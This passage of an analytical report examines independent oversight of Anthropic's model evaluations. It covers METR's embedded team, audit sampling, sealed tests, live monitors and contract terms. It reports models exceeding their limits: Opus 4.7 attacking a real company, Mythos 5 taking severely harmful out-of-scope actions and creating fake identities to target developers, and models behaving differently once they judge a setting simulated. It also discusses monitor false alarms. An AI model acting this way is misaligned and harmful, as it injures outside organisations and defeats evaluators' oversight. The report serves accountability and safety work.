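| Test of internal monitoring, published in March | Three weeks for one employee to look for weaknesses in some of the systems |
| Study of how AI speeds up research, August to October | About 11 weeks of internal data, and interviews with staff |
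| Investigation of the four breaches, agreed by September | Transcripts from a wide period, and staff who may share confidential information |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |

The first row comes from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. At that level, an evaluator can judge whether a company's argument makes sense, but can't easily tell whether the company has left something out. In the case of the fourth breach, even Anthropic didn't know that its first set of transcripts was incomplete, so an honest answer to METR's questions in July would have been wrong.

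On 15 October Anthropic announced the embedded team. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions, for instance of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work.

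Employee-level access lets METR look for records that nobody has offered it. That should make it much harder for Anthropic to leave out an awkward incident, whether on purpose or by mistake. However, Anthropic chose its evaluator and granted the access voluntarily, so it could presumably end the arrangement. Peru's government could similarly remove the head of its forest inspectorate, and did so when inspections became inconvenient.

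### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both sell security services, so neither is a disinterested judge of how much testing AI companies need.

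Krell is right that six people can't read everything. If each read 100 transcripts a day, they would need about 60 years to get through the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged. They could still learn a lot from a sample they choose themselves. At that speed, they could check 3,000 transcripts in a week, which would give them about a 95 per cent chance of seeing a problem that occurs in one transcript in a thousand. But a random sample of 3,000 from Anthropic's first set of 141,006 runs would have had only a 12 per cent chance of including any of the six break-ins.

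A small team is therefore better at finding common failures than rare ones. To find rare ones, it would have to use automated searches, as Anthropic did, and test whether they work. It could plant a few hundred artificial violations among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. This would be a far more informative test than checking whether the search finds four incidents its designers already know about.

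### What METR has published so far

METR's investigation of the breaches had an initial term of eight weeks, which Anthropic and METR could extend. If it began when Anthropic announced it in September, that term would have ended in November. On 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the four incidents. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, but there is no sign yet of independent findings on what happened in Irregular's tests.

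On 5 November METR published the results of its 11-week study, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the breaches. It is still a useful test of how much an evaluator can say after a company has given it access.

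METR said it had "unprecedented access to internal data", but readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "we redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

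McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a study of how to develop AI faster. It would be a much weaker reason to cut a report on a security breach, because other companies need the details to avoid the same mistake. The redactions show how much a company can remove when it has a broad right to cut sensitive material. They don't show that Anthropic has broken its promise to the embedded team, since McCandlish says the study began well before that team and is separate from it.

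Evaluators need checking too. After the summer's incidents, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own tests and reported no evidence that any model had hacked a third party during them. That result is useful, but, like Anthropic's first scan, it comes from an organisation reviewing its own records.

### Clearer scope and a sealed test

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests must run in an environment connected only to the model, and the evaluator should confirm this before each evaluation. The evaluator should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision. It should also make sure that the challenge has a solution, because models that can't reach their target tend to look for another way to finish, which is how Opus 4.7 came to attack a real company.

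Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but a claim becomes false and may lead the model to think that the real internet is part of the simulation.

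Some evidence suggests that clear limits help. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But clear limits don't stop every model. Anthropic built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

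Evaluators also can't isolate every test from the internet. In a separate exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model created fake online identities and targeted real software developers. For tests like this, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

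### Live monitoring

Monitoring a run as it happens can prevent harm that a later review could only discover. Anthropic now asks evaluators to monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network activity with software that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a model goes outside that scope, the software should alert a person and end the run.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Irregular says most existing monitoring tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to make. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 141,006 runs, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms, compared with six real violations. Staff may stop taking alarms seriously if they expect nearly all of them to be false. CrossCert's staff overrode warnings about suspicious certificates, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training exercises.

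A sealed test allows a simpler rule. The model should make no outside connections, so the evaluator can treat any connection as a violation, whatever the model was trying to do. A log at the edge of the network could record these connections without anyone interpreting the transcript. It would have given Anthropic and Irregular an independent record of whether the model was connecting to outside systems, which they were both wrong about.

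Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it developed them after the incidents, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect other kinds of violation.

### Run records and notice of faults

SC Media's commentary proposes three contract terms for the next time an evaluator finds a fault in its systems. The first is a dated record of every run. It would identify the version of the test environment, the network access actually in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and where to find the evidence.

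Suppose an evaluator does 50,000 runs for four customers and later learns that version 12 of its environment was connected to the internet. It can use these records to list every run that used version 12. Otherwise, its staff would have to reconstruct the list from old logs, some of which may no longer exist.

The record is useful only if it shows how the network actually behaved. If Irregular had recorded only the intended setting, its records might have listed the machines as offline. An automatic test that tries to reach an outside address at the start of each run and logs the result would provide a better record. The evaluator would still be keeping the record, so the AI company should receive a copy immediately or ask for a tamper-evident log.

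The second term would require the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty system, even if it found the fault during another customer's test. Irregular informed the other developers within days of hearing from Anthropic, so this term would have changed little for them. The term also wouldn't help the organisations that the models attacked, because they aren't parties to the contract. A further clause could require the evaluator and the AI company to contact any outside organisation that a test has reached.

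The third is *retrospective mapping*, a customer's right to have the evaluator identify which past runs used a faulty configuration. This might have helped Anthropic find the January attack sooner. In July, Anthropic searched the runs it thought could have had internet access. If Irregular had provided a list of every run on the affected systems, Anthropic could have compared it with its own list and sought an explanation for any run that appeared on only one.

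These terms might also help with disputes about what an outside tester did. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the startup Cathedral used AI agents in October 2026 to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems under a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The published accounts don't settle who is right.

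### Investigations and legal duties

Contracts leave the two companies to decide how seriously to investigate their own failure. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for this work. But Anthropic's change of view between July and September supports the proposal, because the company's first explanation, written within a week of finding the incidents, was too generous to its models.

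Some members of Congress want the government to investigate instead. The *Oversight letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents* from Rep. Casar's office calls for hearings, a full investigation of Anthropic's culpability and federal rules to prevent more incidents. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to NDTV. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them, and none responded.

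California's legislature has taken up a different approach in SB 813, a bill about independent verification organisations, which would assess AI companies from outside. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes the bill's progress. How well these organisations could work would depend on who chooses and pays them. If the AI companies do, the organisations could face the same pressure to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.
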